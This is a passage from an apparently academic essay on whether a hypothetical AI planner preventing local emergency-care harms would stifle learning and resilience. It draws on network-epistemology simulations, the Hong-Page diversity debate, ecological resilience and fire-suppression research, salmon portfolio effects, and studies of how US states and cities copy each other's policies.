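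Derex and Boyd designed their game so that a group had to combine two lines of discovery, which favours groups that pursue both. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which players looked for the best spot on a map, had the opposite result: groups with more contact did better. Derex and Boyd explain that those players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so a group that had settled on a poor spot could easily leave it. Improving emergency care may be more like Derex and Boyd's game if a discovery about ambulances only helps once another town has reorganised its hospitals. It is more like the map search if towns can switch freely between complete systems. Derex and Boyd also warn that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups tend to lose skills and to invent more slowly. A later paper, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), concludes that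 an intermediate level of division is best.

Research on peptic ulcers is a well-known case of scientists agreeing too soon. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors attributed ulcers to stomach acid and others to bacteria. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from over 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria in any of them, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for more than twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that it was correct, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

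The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this kind of mistake as a bandit problem with several players. Each simulated researcher uses whichever treatment looks better to her and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. If every researcher sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the error. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which each researcher heard from only two others took longer to agree but were more often right.

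*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran these simulations with other settings and found that limited contact helped only on hard problems. Zollman had made one treatment work 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. In groups of six, where each researcher treats 1,000 patients a round, the advantage of limited contact drops to about two percentage points if the better treatment works 51% of the time, and vanishes at 53%. It also shrinks as researchers collect more data. Rosenstock and her colleagues conclude that reducing contact is poor general advice. But they think one of Zollman's broader findings, that groups benefit from transient diversity, holds across models. Transient diversity is variation that lasts long enough for people to test their options and then gives way to agreement.

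In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2023), Paul Smaldino and colleagues extend this idea to many other ways of improving group decisions. They argue that stubbornness, communication errors and sparse networks can all help by keeping people from agreeing too early. These can also prevent agreement altogether, and Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever maintains variation can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. For the towns, each year of delay in copying a real success allows up to 1,000 more injuries.

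An AI that wanted the towns to keep learning would have little reason to hide results. The difference between 90 and 120 injuries is large, and after a year or two of figures the towns' problem looks more like Rosenstock's easy cases than Zollman's hard ones. The AI could publish everything at once and advise the towns to switch in batches, perhaps ten at a time. This would expose a false success before most towns had copied it, and keep other systems in use for a while in case one proved even better.

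### The dispute over diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 result that "diversity trumps ability" seems to offer a reason not to let an AI design every town's system, even if it plans better than any council. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation behind that result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where higher points stand for better answers to a problem. A problem-solver is a set of three numbers from 1 to 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. It checks whether the point 4 steps ahead is higher, moves there if so, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats until it can't improve. In a team, each member starts where the previous one got stuck.

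Across 1,000 rings, teams of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53. Teams of nine solvers picked at random averaged 94.82 and did better on 97.6% of the rings. The best solvers tend to use the same few numbers, so when one gets stuck, the others usually can't help.

Grim and colleagues don't think this shows that diverse groups beat experts. The best solver on a random ring is just lucky, because its numbers will work no better than any others on the next ring. When they smoothed the rings, so that nearby points had similar heights, skill carried over from one ring to another, and past a certain smoothness teams of the best solvers beat random teams. The margin was small, 0.760 against 0.756 in one case, and the random teams regained their lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of numbers. Real problems in emergency care surely have some of this regularity,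 since a doctor who is good at treating strokes in one town will be good at it in the next.

Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, which critics have judged more harshly. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates how it works with four possible answers, from *a* (the worst) to *d* (the best). One solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but cannot improve *b*. Another can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, each gets stuck alone, but together they reach *d*. Copies of the best solver would all get stuck at the same place, so a group that contains everyone beats a group of copies.

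In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem shows little more than this. Hong and Page left out a condition it needs, and once she supplies it, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. She also observes that the theorem compares large groups of clones, so it doesn't help anyone hiring people. Ten human painters, unlike ten copies of one algorithm, would not paint the same wall ten times. Thompson also thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, since the teams that scored highest on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than typical random ones. Grim and colleagues answer this last point by measuring diversity differently. Teams they chose to cover as many different numbers as possible beat the random teams, so the benefit probably comes from coverage.

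Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions he considers more realistic. He still counts diversity as one important factor among others, and the argument about the towns requires no more than that. The objection about clones is weaker here than in hiring, because a hundred copies of one AI might well give every town the same plan unless someone told them to vary it, while a hundred councils would have somewhat different ideas.

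A more serious problem with resting the case for trials on the theorem is that Hong and Page assume no solver ever makes an answer worse, so adding another one can't do any harm. But the town's plan will probably make things worse. The theorem therefore leaves out the harm that an AI would have to weigh.

### Who bears the cost

The sum doesn't show how the injuries are divided among towns. The trial town bears all 17 of the expected extra injuries. If every town copies a success, the expected benefit is 2,000 fewer injuries, of which the trial town gets one hundredth, or 20. It comes out slightly ahead, but only after 17 years. A council that waits for another town to go first can expect the same 20 fewer injuries without the 17 extra ones. Every council therefore has a reason to wait, and if they all do, no town learns whether the idea works.

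March found a similar imbalance in his simulation. Before everyone agreed, slow adopters of the code produced most of the gains in knowledge, but fast adopters enjoyed most of them. He saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to be slow when others were fast.

The other 99 towns could pay the trial town to go first, which might well persuade its council, but the town's residents would bear the risk of injury. Even if the plan succeeds, most of the people it spares in later years will not be the people who took the risk in the first year. The most likely outcome is that it fails, in which case 20 more people in the town are seriously injured and the other 99 towns learn not to copy it. The trial is still a good bet by the sum, but we can't tell from the sum whether it is fair to those 20 people.

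## What ecology shows about disturbance and diversity

In the sum for the hundred towns, variation is useful only when it helps someone find a better system. Ecologists have other reasons to value it. Some argue that a forest where small fires burn is less likely to have a disastrous one, and that a fishery with many separate stocks is safer than a fishery with one. If societies work in the same way, an AI that prevented every local harm might make a society more fragile, even if there were no better system left to find.

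### Stability and resilience

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguishes stability from resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its populations. If the system is a ball in a bowl, stability is how quickly the ball settles back at the bottom after a push, and resilience is how hard a push would send it over the rim.

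The spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada have low stability but high resilience. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the trees, is very rare in most years, but Holling counts six outbreaks since the early 1700s. An outbreak requires mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. It destroys much of the mature fir, does less damage to spruce, and does none to birch. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, and it would eventually eliminate them if there were no budworm. The outbreaks therefore maintain the mix of trees.

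The Great Lakes fisheries had the opposite problem. Several stocks gave large catches for years, then collapsed suddenly and showed no sign of recovering when people fished less. Holling warns that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch may make it more stable but less resilient, so that a rare event it could once have survived destroys it.

Emergency care in the hundred towns is very stable, with 100 serious injuries per town every year. But that figure doesn't show what would happen in an extraordinary winter, or if the only supplier of an essential drug went bankrupt. For a society, Holling's resilience is close to robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change or parts of it fail. An AI that looked only at yearly injuries might keep the towns stable without noticing that they had become less robust.

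Holling wants managers to keep their options open, preserve differences between places and expect to be surprised. He says this doesn't require a "precise capacity to predict the future", only the ability to design systems that can absorb whatever happens. This is a useful version of premise 1, because the AI could be excellent at forecasting and still miss one large shock in thirty years. But it isn't yet a reason to tolerate injuries, because the AI could also prepare for surprises in ways that injure nobody, such as keeping spare ambulances and a second supplier.

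### Putting out every small fire

Putting out every wildfire is the ecological policy most like preventing every accident. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which suppression can backfire. The better known is the fire suppression paradox. A small fire burns dead wood and undergrowth, so when a crew puts it out, that fuel stays in the forest and makes a later fire harder to stop. The other is the suppression bias, which occurs even if no fuel builds up. Crews can easily put out a mild fire in damp weather but can do almost nothing about an intense one in a drought, so the fires that escape them are mostly the worst ones.

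Kreider and colleagues isolated the bias with a simulation based on the forests of western North America. Each simulated fire started on a random day with random weather, and they ran it under five policies: no suppression, three increasingly aggressive forms of ordinary suppression, and what they call progressive suppression, in which crews let mild fires spread and concentrate on intense ones.

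In the model, maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity by as much as about a century of climate change would. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% under no suppression. Under progressive suppression, the high-severity share was about 17% lower than with no suppression. The model treats fuel and terrain as uniform within each fire, but its pattern of fire sizes is close to the real one in the United States, where 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned. It also leaves out the build-up of fuel, so it may understate the total effect of suppression.

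These figures don't show that suppression does more harm than good. Kreider and colleagues point out that it reduces the total area burned. Some of the rise in average severity is also arithmetic. If an AI prevented every broken wrist in the towns but only some of the spinal injuries, the average injury would become more serious, and nobody would be worse off. They also find that, as the simulated climate dries, the burned area doubles every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years under none. This finding needs the same caution, because the burned area under suppression starts from a lower level. They still have reason to care about the rate as well as the total, because a society has to adapt faster when its normal conditions change faster, and people who only see terrible fires are less likely to support letting mild ones burn.

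The bias toward severe fires also depends on crews being less able to stop large fires than small ones. An AI that could stop the worst failures as easily as the small ones would leave no severe failures behind. So the comparison with fire is much stronger if preventing small harms causes something to build up in a society, as putting out small fires lets fuel build up in a forest.

Secret rescues could have this effect. If the AI quietly kept every town at or below 100 serious injuries a year, a town's system could deteriorate for years without anyone noticing, while its crews lost practice at coping alone. If the AI then broke down for a week, all the hidden faults would appear at once. Publishing every rescue would reduce this danger, and regular practice without the AI would reduce it further. Blocking a dangerous trial before it began seems less likely to cause a similar buildup. The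 town would lose a chance to learn, but its existing system would be no weaker. The fire analogy is therefore a better argument against hiding failures than against preventing them.

Suppressing wildfires doesn't always lead to larger ones. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Catalonia, discusses work by the fire researcher Max Moritz, who concluded that suppression does not cause large fires in the long term in landscapes such as California's shrublands. The study itself finds that suppression and the pattern of the landscape together strongly influence fires in Catalonia.

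Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, see the same failure across natural resource management. An agency tries to control some unwelcome variation and often succeeds at first. But the control also reduces the system's natural variation, which leaves it less able to absorb the next shock. They propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. They think more regulation can't solve the problem, and recommend incentives and more flexible agencies.

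But Holling and Meffe's argument is conditional. They say that command and control assumes a problem with clear boundaries and fairly simple causes, and that it does serious damage when people apply it to complex systems they don't understand. An AI might understand emergency care better than any agency has ever understood a river, and some harms do have clear boundaries. Vaccination campaigns had eradicated smallpox by 1980, for example. Countries then stopped vaccinating, and a vulnerability built up like fuel in an unburned forest. Most younger people now lack the protection that the vaccine gave against related viruses such as mpox, but nobody would bring smallpox back for that reason.

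### Variety as insurance

Variation can also limit the damage from shocks that nobody manages to prevent. In 1999, the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau set out a theory of this called the insurance hypothesis. In a changing environment, having more species can make an ecosystem's total output steadier, because some species do well when others do badly. It can also raise average output, because whichever species suits the new conditions can take over. According to *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes*, output becomes steadier only if the species react differently to changes in the environment, and it rises only if the best performers become dominant.

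Counting species can therefore mislead, because stability depends on response diversity, which *Combining field experiments and predictive models* defines as differences between species in how they respond to an outside disturbance. A meadow with thirty grasses that all wither in a drought is not protected by having thirty. Similarly, ten emergency plans that share a video link give no protection against a telephone failure. *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, which combines a meta-analysis with a model, finds that the benefit of response diversity also depends on how the species affect one another.

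The effect of these shared weaknesses is easy to calculate. Suppose that *n* parts of a system each have variance σ², a measure of how much they fluctuate, and that every pair has correlation *r*, which is 0 if the two fluctuate independently and 1 if they move together exactly. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With ten independent parts, the variance of the average is 0.10σ², 90% less than for a single part. If *r* is 0.5, it is (1 + 9 × 0.5)σ²/10 = 0.55σ². Adding more parts then hardly helps, because shared fluctuations don't average out. A hundred parts still leave 0.505σ², and no number of parts can bring the variance below 0.5σ². Ten parts with *r* = 0.4 do better, at 0.46σ². A hundred towns that all took one AI's advice, and so shared its mistakes, might have less insurance than ten towns that didn't all rely on the same AI.

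The best-known example is the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska, which consist of several hundred separate populations. In 2010 Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated from five decades of data that if the bay had held a single uniform population, the yearly number of returning fish would have been 2.2 times as variable and the fishery would have had to close ten times as often. Ecologists call this stabilizing effect a portfolio effect, after investors' practice of holding many different shares.

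Salmon hatcheries in California's Central Valley are a closer parallel to an AI that prevents local harm. Five hatcheries release about 32 million young Chinook salmon a year, and since the 1980s managers have increasingly trucked them downstream to spare them the dangerous journey to the sea. Dedrick and Baskett (2018), in *Integrating Genetic and Demographic Effects of Connectivity on Population Stability*, explain that young salmon swimming downstream learn the scents that later guide them home to breed. Trucked fish miss this, so many breed in the wrong stream. Genetic distance between the valley's populations averages only 0.017, compared with 0.071 for similar populations in British Columbia. When food appeared late in the ocean in 2005 and 2006, all the valley's populations suffered, and the fishery closed in 2008 and 2009.

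The valley had changed in many other ways, including through dams and lost habitat, so Dedrick and Baskett built a model of two creeks, one with a hatchery, to see whether trucking could weaken the portfolio effect on its own. In the model, trucking the fish a longer distance raised the average number of salmon but also made the number more variable. This trade-off was much stronger when the model included gene mixing as well as fish movement. If gene mixing is the main cause in the real valley, ending the trucking wouldn't quickly restore the old differences between salmon populations.

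Saving the young fish made the populations more alike, much as premise 3 would predict. But this happened because the trucks bypassed the part of the journey in which the fish learned where to return. Making the river safer might have saved many of them without this effect. Similarly, an AI could help each town make its own system safer instead of replacing it with a standard one.

Evidence from other salmon rivers is mixed. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that over 40 years more than 90% of the Chinook populations in the Snake River basin began to rise and fall more closely together, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. Hatchery production in the Snake River basin increased over the same period. On the Skeena River in British Columbia, however, Price et al. (2021) found that the diversity of sockeye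 populations fell by 70% over a century, but total returns did not become more variable. They think artificial production may have steadied the total, which suggests that managers can replace some of the stability that natural diversity provides. Artificial production didn't help everyone, since salmon became scarcer across much of the watershed, probably including places where Indigenous communities fish.

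The Skeena also shows that a portfolio protects those who depend on the total more than those who depend on one part. A cannery that buys from every river depends on the total catch, so it can ignore a bad year in one of them. But a patient in a town with a failing ambulance service gains nothing from a good year in the next town unless that town can send help.

Insurance also doesn't have to reduce the average amount of harm. Suppose every emergency system has a 1% chance each year of a breakdown that causes 100 extra serious injuries in each town using it. If a hundred towns all use the same system, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 extra injuries. If they use ten systems, with ten towns on each, and the breakdowns are independent, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one breakdown, but each causes only 1,000 extra injuries. The expected number is 100 a year in both cases. Using different systems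 replaces a rare national disaster with more frequent local harms. That may well be better, because when one system fails, the ninety towns using the others can treat some of the patients from the ten affected towns. But if nine of the ten systems were slightly worse in ordinary years, causing three more injuries per town, the ninety towns using them would have 270 more injuries a year.

Insurance and learning also conflict. If all hundred towns copy a success, they all have the same weaknesses. They can get both benefits only if some towns keep systems that seem inferior, or if the AI finds systems that are about equally good but fail for different reasons.

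### Why more variety isn't always safer

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed that more varied and complicated systems are not always more robust. He imagined a community in which every species, left alone, would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance. He then added random links, so that a change in one species pushed the numbers of others up or down. Let *S* be the number of species, *C* the share of possible links that are present, and *s* the typical strength of a link. When *S* is large, the community is almost certainly stable if *s*√(*SC*) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1.

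Each species is affected by about *SC* others. These effects are random, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. The 1 represents the species' own tendency to return to normal. If *s* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.1, a community of 100 species scores 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and is stable. With 200 species the score is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, so a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. At these values of *s* and *C*, a community becomes unstable above about 111 species.

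Real ecosystems don't seem to follow this rule. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) calculated the stability of 116 marine, freshwater and land food webs. They found no association between stability and the number of species, the share of possible links that exist or the strength of those links. The webs became less stable when the researchers shuffled them to remove their regularities. The most important regularity was the mix of many weak links and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced it with a flatter distribution of link strengths, the more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted.

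Ecologists still disagree about which structures help make ecosystems stable. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's mathematics to different kinds of relationship between species. They report that a network of predators and prey is less likely to be stable when weak links greatly outnumber strong ones. They also prove that a predator-prey network can be stable at any size if each predator and its prey affect each other closely enough.

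In one set of May's examples, communities of 12 species with links scattered at random were practically never stable, but 35% were stable when the same number of links lay entirely within three separate groups of four species. This is more hopeful for the towns, because it suggests that the danger would come less from having many different systems than from tangled connections between them. If a hundred different ambulance services all borrowed each other's crews and beds, trouble in one might spread to the rest.

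May's result also concerns stability in Holling's sense, the return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Holling observes that complex systems might fluctuate more but persist better if they have several equilibria to move between. May's result therefore refutes the idea that complexity always stabilizes a system, but it does not show that varied systems are more likely to collapse.

The intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which the ecologist Joseph Connell popularized in 1978, holds that a place has the most species when disturbances are neither too rare nor too frequent. *Experimental disturbance and productivity gradients drive community diversity in aquatic mesocosms* gives the usual reasoning, which is that the best competitors drive out everything else when there is little disturbance, and few species survive when there is a lot. If the hypothesis held, it might suggest by analogy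 a simple rule for tolerating harm, that an AI should allow a moderate number of failures, enough to keep any single way of life from taking over.

The ecologist Jeremy Fox argued in *The intermediate disturbance hypothesis should be abandoned* (2013) that field studies rarely find the predicted peak in diversity at intermediate levels of disturbance, and that the three main explanations for it are logically invalid. He thought disturbance can affect diversity, but not for the reasons people usually give. Sheil and Burslem (2013) replied that ecologists should define the hypothesis more precisely rather than abandon it, because it remains useful and critics often attack theories that Connell never held.

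In later studies, diversity peaked at intermediate levels of disturbance in some cases but not in others. In *Disturbance–diversity relationships of microbial communities change based on growth substrate*, bacteria living on cellulose were most diverse when researchers disturbed them every third day, while bacteria living on glucose were most diverse with daily disturbance, the highest rate in the experiment. *Vertebrate Community Responses to Livestock Grazing in an Ancient Mediterranean Rangeland System* reported signs of an intermediate peak among insect-eating land animals but none among birds. If the best amount of disturbance for bacteria depends on what they eat, an AI could hardly take the best number of ambulance failures from a general law and would have to study ambulances themselves.

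### Where the comparison with societies breaks down

Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, describes how people working on public health and critical infrastructure now use Holling's idea of resilience as a norm that systems should meet. But an ecosystem has no aims, and Holling defined its resilience only by whether it persists. He borrowed the idea that evolution is a game in which the only reward is to stay in the game. People want more from a society than persistence. Slavery survived wars, famines and changes of dynasty for thousands of years, so it was highly resilient by Holling's measure. An AI that wanted societies to adapt therefore couldn't judge its success by which institutions lasted.

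Trees also have no claims against anyone, so a forester can call a budworm outbreak a success if the forest comes back. The 20 patients with serious injuries, however, may have been wronged. Ecology can therefore bear on whether variation protects a society, but not on premise 5, which says that leaving the victims unprotected is permissible. Fire policy already treats people differently from trees. Letting more mild fires burn would probably mean more days of light smoke, and Kreider and colleagues recommend air filters and public clean-air rooms for the people exposed to it.

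Selection also works differently in ecosystems and societies. A badly adapted type of organism becomes rare because its members die or fail to breed, so natural selection requires losses. A town can drop a bad ambulance system after reading another town's report. It can even learn from failures that the AI caught in time, if the AI publishes them. Injuries may sometimes be the only way to discover that a system is bad, but their value is then as evidence, so an AI should always look for a less harmful way to get the same evidence.

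People can also plan disturbances. In prescribed burning, managers set mild fires when the weather and fuel are suitable, which reduces the fuel for later fires. Many Indigenous peoples have burned land on purpose for much longer, a practice ecologists call cultural burning. Kreider and colleagues think intentional fires also make it easier to let some wildfires burn, because the intentional fires break up the landscape. Philip Higuera, one of the researchers, told the university's press office that people must learn to accept more fires "when safely possible" (University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024)).

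An AI could similarly withdraw its help from one of the towns for an hour on a quiet night, with spare crews standing by, to check that the town can cope alone. It could also test a new system first on patients who had agreed to take part. These methods would provide much of the benefit of disturbance with a fraction of the harm. They weaken premise 3, which holds only if preventing the harm would also prevent the variation.

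Planned disturbances wouldn't remove all the risk. In 2022, fires that the US Forest Service had set deliberately escaped and became the largest wildfire in New Mexico's recorded history, destroying hundreds of homes. A planned disturbance also tests only what the planner thought of testing. A manager can burn a hillside on a calm day to prepare for a dry summer, but the town came up with its own plan for treating emergencies at home, and an AI that scheduled all the experiments might never have included it.

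## Whether states and cities learn from each other's experiments

A local policy that no central planner would have thought of helps other places only if they notice it, judge correctly whether it works, and copy it if it does. Federal countries, which divide power between a national government and states or provinces, have a long record of local trials that others could have copied. Americans often call their states laboratories of democracy, an image from a court case about the ice business.

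### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared making ice for sale a public business. Anyone opening an ice plant needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants met the local need. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann bought land there and began building a plant without applying for a licence, the company sued to stop him. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1932) ruled for Liebmann by six votes to two. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that selling ice was an ordinary trade, like selling groceries, and that the law fostered monopoly instead of protecting the public.

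Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He pointed out that Oklahoma had regulated ice companies for 17 years before the act, and that ice was a necessity in a hot state where household refrigerators were still a luxury. He was writing in the Depression, when nobody knew what would bring back employment, and he thought judges should be slow to forbid attempts to find out. He considered it a strength of the federal system that one state could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens chose, and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

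This nearly describes local harm, though the part about risk isn't always true. A state that lets its factories pollute a river sends some of the damage to the states downstream. Brandeis also assumed that the citizens had chosen the experiment, and Liebmann plainly hadn't. *Should Ice-making Be a Regulated Utility?*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, adds that Oklahoma's experiment was to stop private firms from experimenting. A trial can therefore increase the variation between states while reducing it within one. The town's plan might do the same if it made every doctor there treat emergencies in one new way.

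Sutherland did not deny that states may experiment, but he held that they may not give up "certain essentials of liberty" for the sake of an experiment. Liebmann's right to sell ice was a weak example. According to the encyclopedia article *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, later decisions that gave legislatures broad authority have effectively superseded the ruling, although the Court never overruled it. Freedom of the press, another of Sutherland's examples, has held up much better.

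### Why governments may experiment too little

Each council is tempted to free-ride by letting another town go first. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) applies this idea to politicians seeking re-election. Suppose a mayor has a 70% chance of re-election if she changes nothing, 95% after a successful trial and 20% after a failed one. If the trial has a 10% chance of success, running it would cut her chance of re-election to 27.5%. She would do better to wait and copy another town's success. But a mayor who is likely to lose anyway may gain from the trial. If his chance is 10% now and would be 5% after a failure, the same trial raises it to 14%.

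In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied the American welfare reform of 1996 and found that governors with strong electoral support were less likely to experiment than governors with little. Governors who could not stand again experimented more than those seeking re-election. The places that run trials may therefore be the ones whose politicians have the least to lose, regardless of whether the trials are worth running.

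Free-riding doesn't always reduce experimentation. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002), local governments have several untested policies to choose from, and each may learn more by trying one that nobody else is trying than by matching a neighbour. Governments that want to learn from each other then try different policies, as Brandeis hoped.

Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, are less hopeful about the kind of variety this produces. Their model has two districts whose voters want somewhat different policies. Each district picks a policy and then decides whether to try to improve it at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and success makes the policy better by 1. Both districts then see the results, and each either keeps its own policy or copies the other's. Copying is less attractive the further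 the other district's policy is from what its own voters want.

In one of Callander and Harstad's examples, *p* is 1/3 and *k* is 1/4. A district on its own would experiment, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the district's own attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The probability of that is *p*(1 − *p*) = 2/9, which is less than 1/4, so the district waits. But a success in that situation would help both districts, so the attempt is worth 4/9 to the two together and ought to go ahead.

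The neighbour can change the district's mind by choosing a policy that the district would dislike. If copying would cost the district an amount *d* in unsuitability, its own success is worth something even when the neighbour succeeds too, and the value of its attempt rises to

*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²*d*.

With these figures, that reaches 1/4 when *d* is 1/4. The neighbour therefore has to choose a policy so unsuitable for the district that copying it would waste a quarter of the gain. The district reasons the same way about the neighbour, and both may move away from what their own voters want in order to be hard to copy. Both would be better off if they agreed to stop, and best off if each moved slightly towards the other, so that a success in either place would be useful in both.

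This happens in the model only when the districts are moderately similar. If they are nearly identical, one experiments and the other copies it. If they are very different, each experiments to suit itself and learns little from the other. A real council probably wouldn't make its ambulance plan worse on purpose so that its neighbours will do their own research. But it gains nothing by making the plan easy for others to use, so it may well design one around its own roads and hospital software.

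Callander and Harstad propose gradual centralization as a remedy. The central government lets the two districts experiment, then makes them adopt the same policy. If only one experiment has succeeded, it imposes that policy. If both have succeeded or both have failed, it picks the one closer to what the national median voter wants. This gives each district more reason to experiment, because a district that waits risks having to adopt a policy that suits it badly. Each also has a reason to choose a moderate policy, which is more likely to be picked. In a 2015 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Callander says that this guidance is "not a power grab" and is what the districts need to work properly as laboratories.

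Imposing one policy on everyone is wasteful at the time, because somebody has to give up a policy that suited them, so it is worthwhile only if the prospect of it improves the earlier experiments enough. In the basic model of the 2013 version of Callander and Harstad's paper, it can be worthwhile only if experiments usually fail, and it never is once the number of districts reaches 1/*p*, where *p* is an experiment's chance of success. For the town's trial, with its 10% chance of success, that limit is ten. If a hundred towns all tried something, another town would almost certainly succeed, so a council would have little hope that the centre would choose its policy and less reason to pay for a trial.

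A fee for copying does better. If districts have to pay to copy each other's successes, each has a reason to experiment and to try something the other would want to copy. In the model, the right fee produces the best possible outcome without central control.

### What American states and cities copy

The theory assumes that governments copy what works. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, tested this on the Children's Health Insurance Program. The federal government pays most of the cost of insuring children in poorer families, and states design their own schemes. For each year from 1998 to 2001, he compared pairs of states to see whether one had changed its scheme to be more like the other's. States were more likely to copy successful schemes than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and more to legislatures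 than to administrative agencies. A town that finds a safer but more expensive ambulance system may therefore have trouble getting others to adopt it.

Volden's result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme over four years. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each year, they tested which earlier adopters best predicted the next states to pass a law: nearby states, states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly in presidential elections, or states under the same party's control.

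Until the 1990s, the policies of nearby states were the best predictor of which policies a state would adopt. Their influence has hardly changed, measuring 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s on DellaVigna and Kim's scale. Over the same period, the figure for states that vote alike rose from 0.10 to 0.48. Sharing a governing party had been an unreliable predictor but became the strongest, at 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. Controlling for voters' opinions on policy barely reduces the effect of party control, so the change seems to come more from politicians than from the public.

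States joined Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans, in the 1960s in an order that had almost nothing to do with how they voted. But in the 2010s, when the federal government offered to pay the full cost of extending Medicaid to more people, and later 90%, the response was partisan. Democratic states mostly accepted early, while many Republican states delayed or refused, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

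Among the small group of laws that economists had evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that party now helps to predict the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. This suggests that many towns run by one party might not learn from a trial run by the other party's council. It doesn't prove that states ignore results, because most of the 602 laws have no such evaluation and the patterns are mainly descriptive. If half of the towns refused to copy a success because of party, the expected number of injuries prevented would fall from 2,000 to about 1,000.

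Cities don't always learn from their own trials either. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a new or reworded message, such as a letter asking drivers to pay overdue fines. The cities went on to use only 27% of the messages they had tested, even though the messages cost very little and city staff had helped to design them.

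The trial results made surprisingly little difference to which messages the cities adopted. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the cities adopted 10 of the 33 messages that had clearly worked (30%), 6 of the 24 with positive but uncertain results, and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or a negative one. Experts had predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the clear successes. The sample is small, so evidence may matter more than it appears to here. Adoption rose from 17% for the least effective third of messages to 38% for the most effective third, but this could be due to chance.

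Habit mattered far more. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases when the trial had reworded a letter they already sent, but they kept sending a new kind of letter in only 6 of 52 cases. In most of the other 46, they stopped sending anything. As a result, the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every effective message. City employees told DellaVigna and colleagues that it would help if leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful options. An AI that only published better figures might therefore change little. But information alone does sometimes work. In a Brazilian experiment that DellaVigna and colleagues cite, mayors who heard about a successful reminder letter to taxpayers became more likely to use one.

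### Copying failures as well as successes

These adoption rates are a rough guide to *c*, the chance that the towns copy a success. A new ambulance system is more like a new letter than a reworded one, so the relevant rate is probably nearer 12% than 67%, and towns may be even less likely to copy a trial run elsewhere. But 12% is still far above the 0.9% at which the town's trial breaks even. At that rate, the trial would prevent an expected 240 injuries over twenty years, against 17 extra injuries in the trial year.

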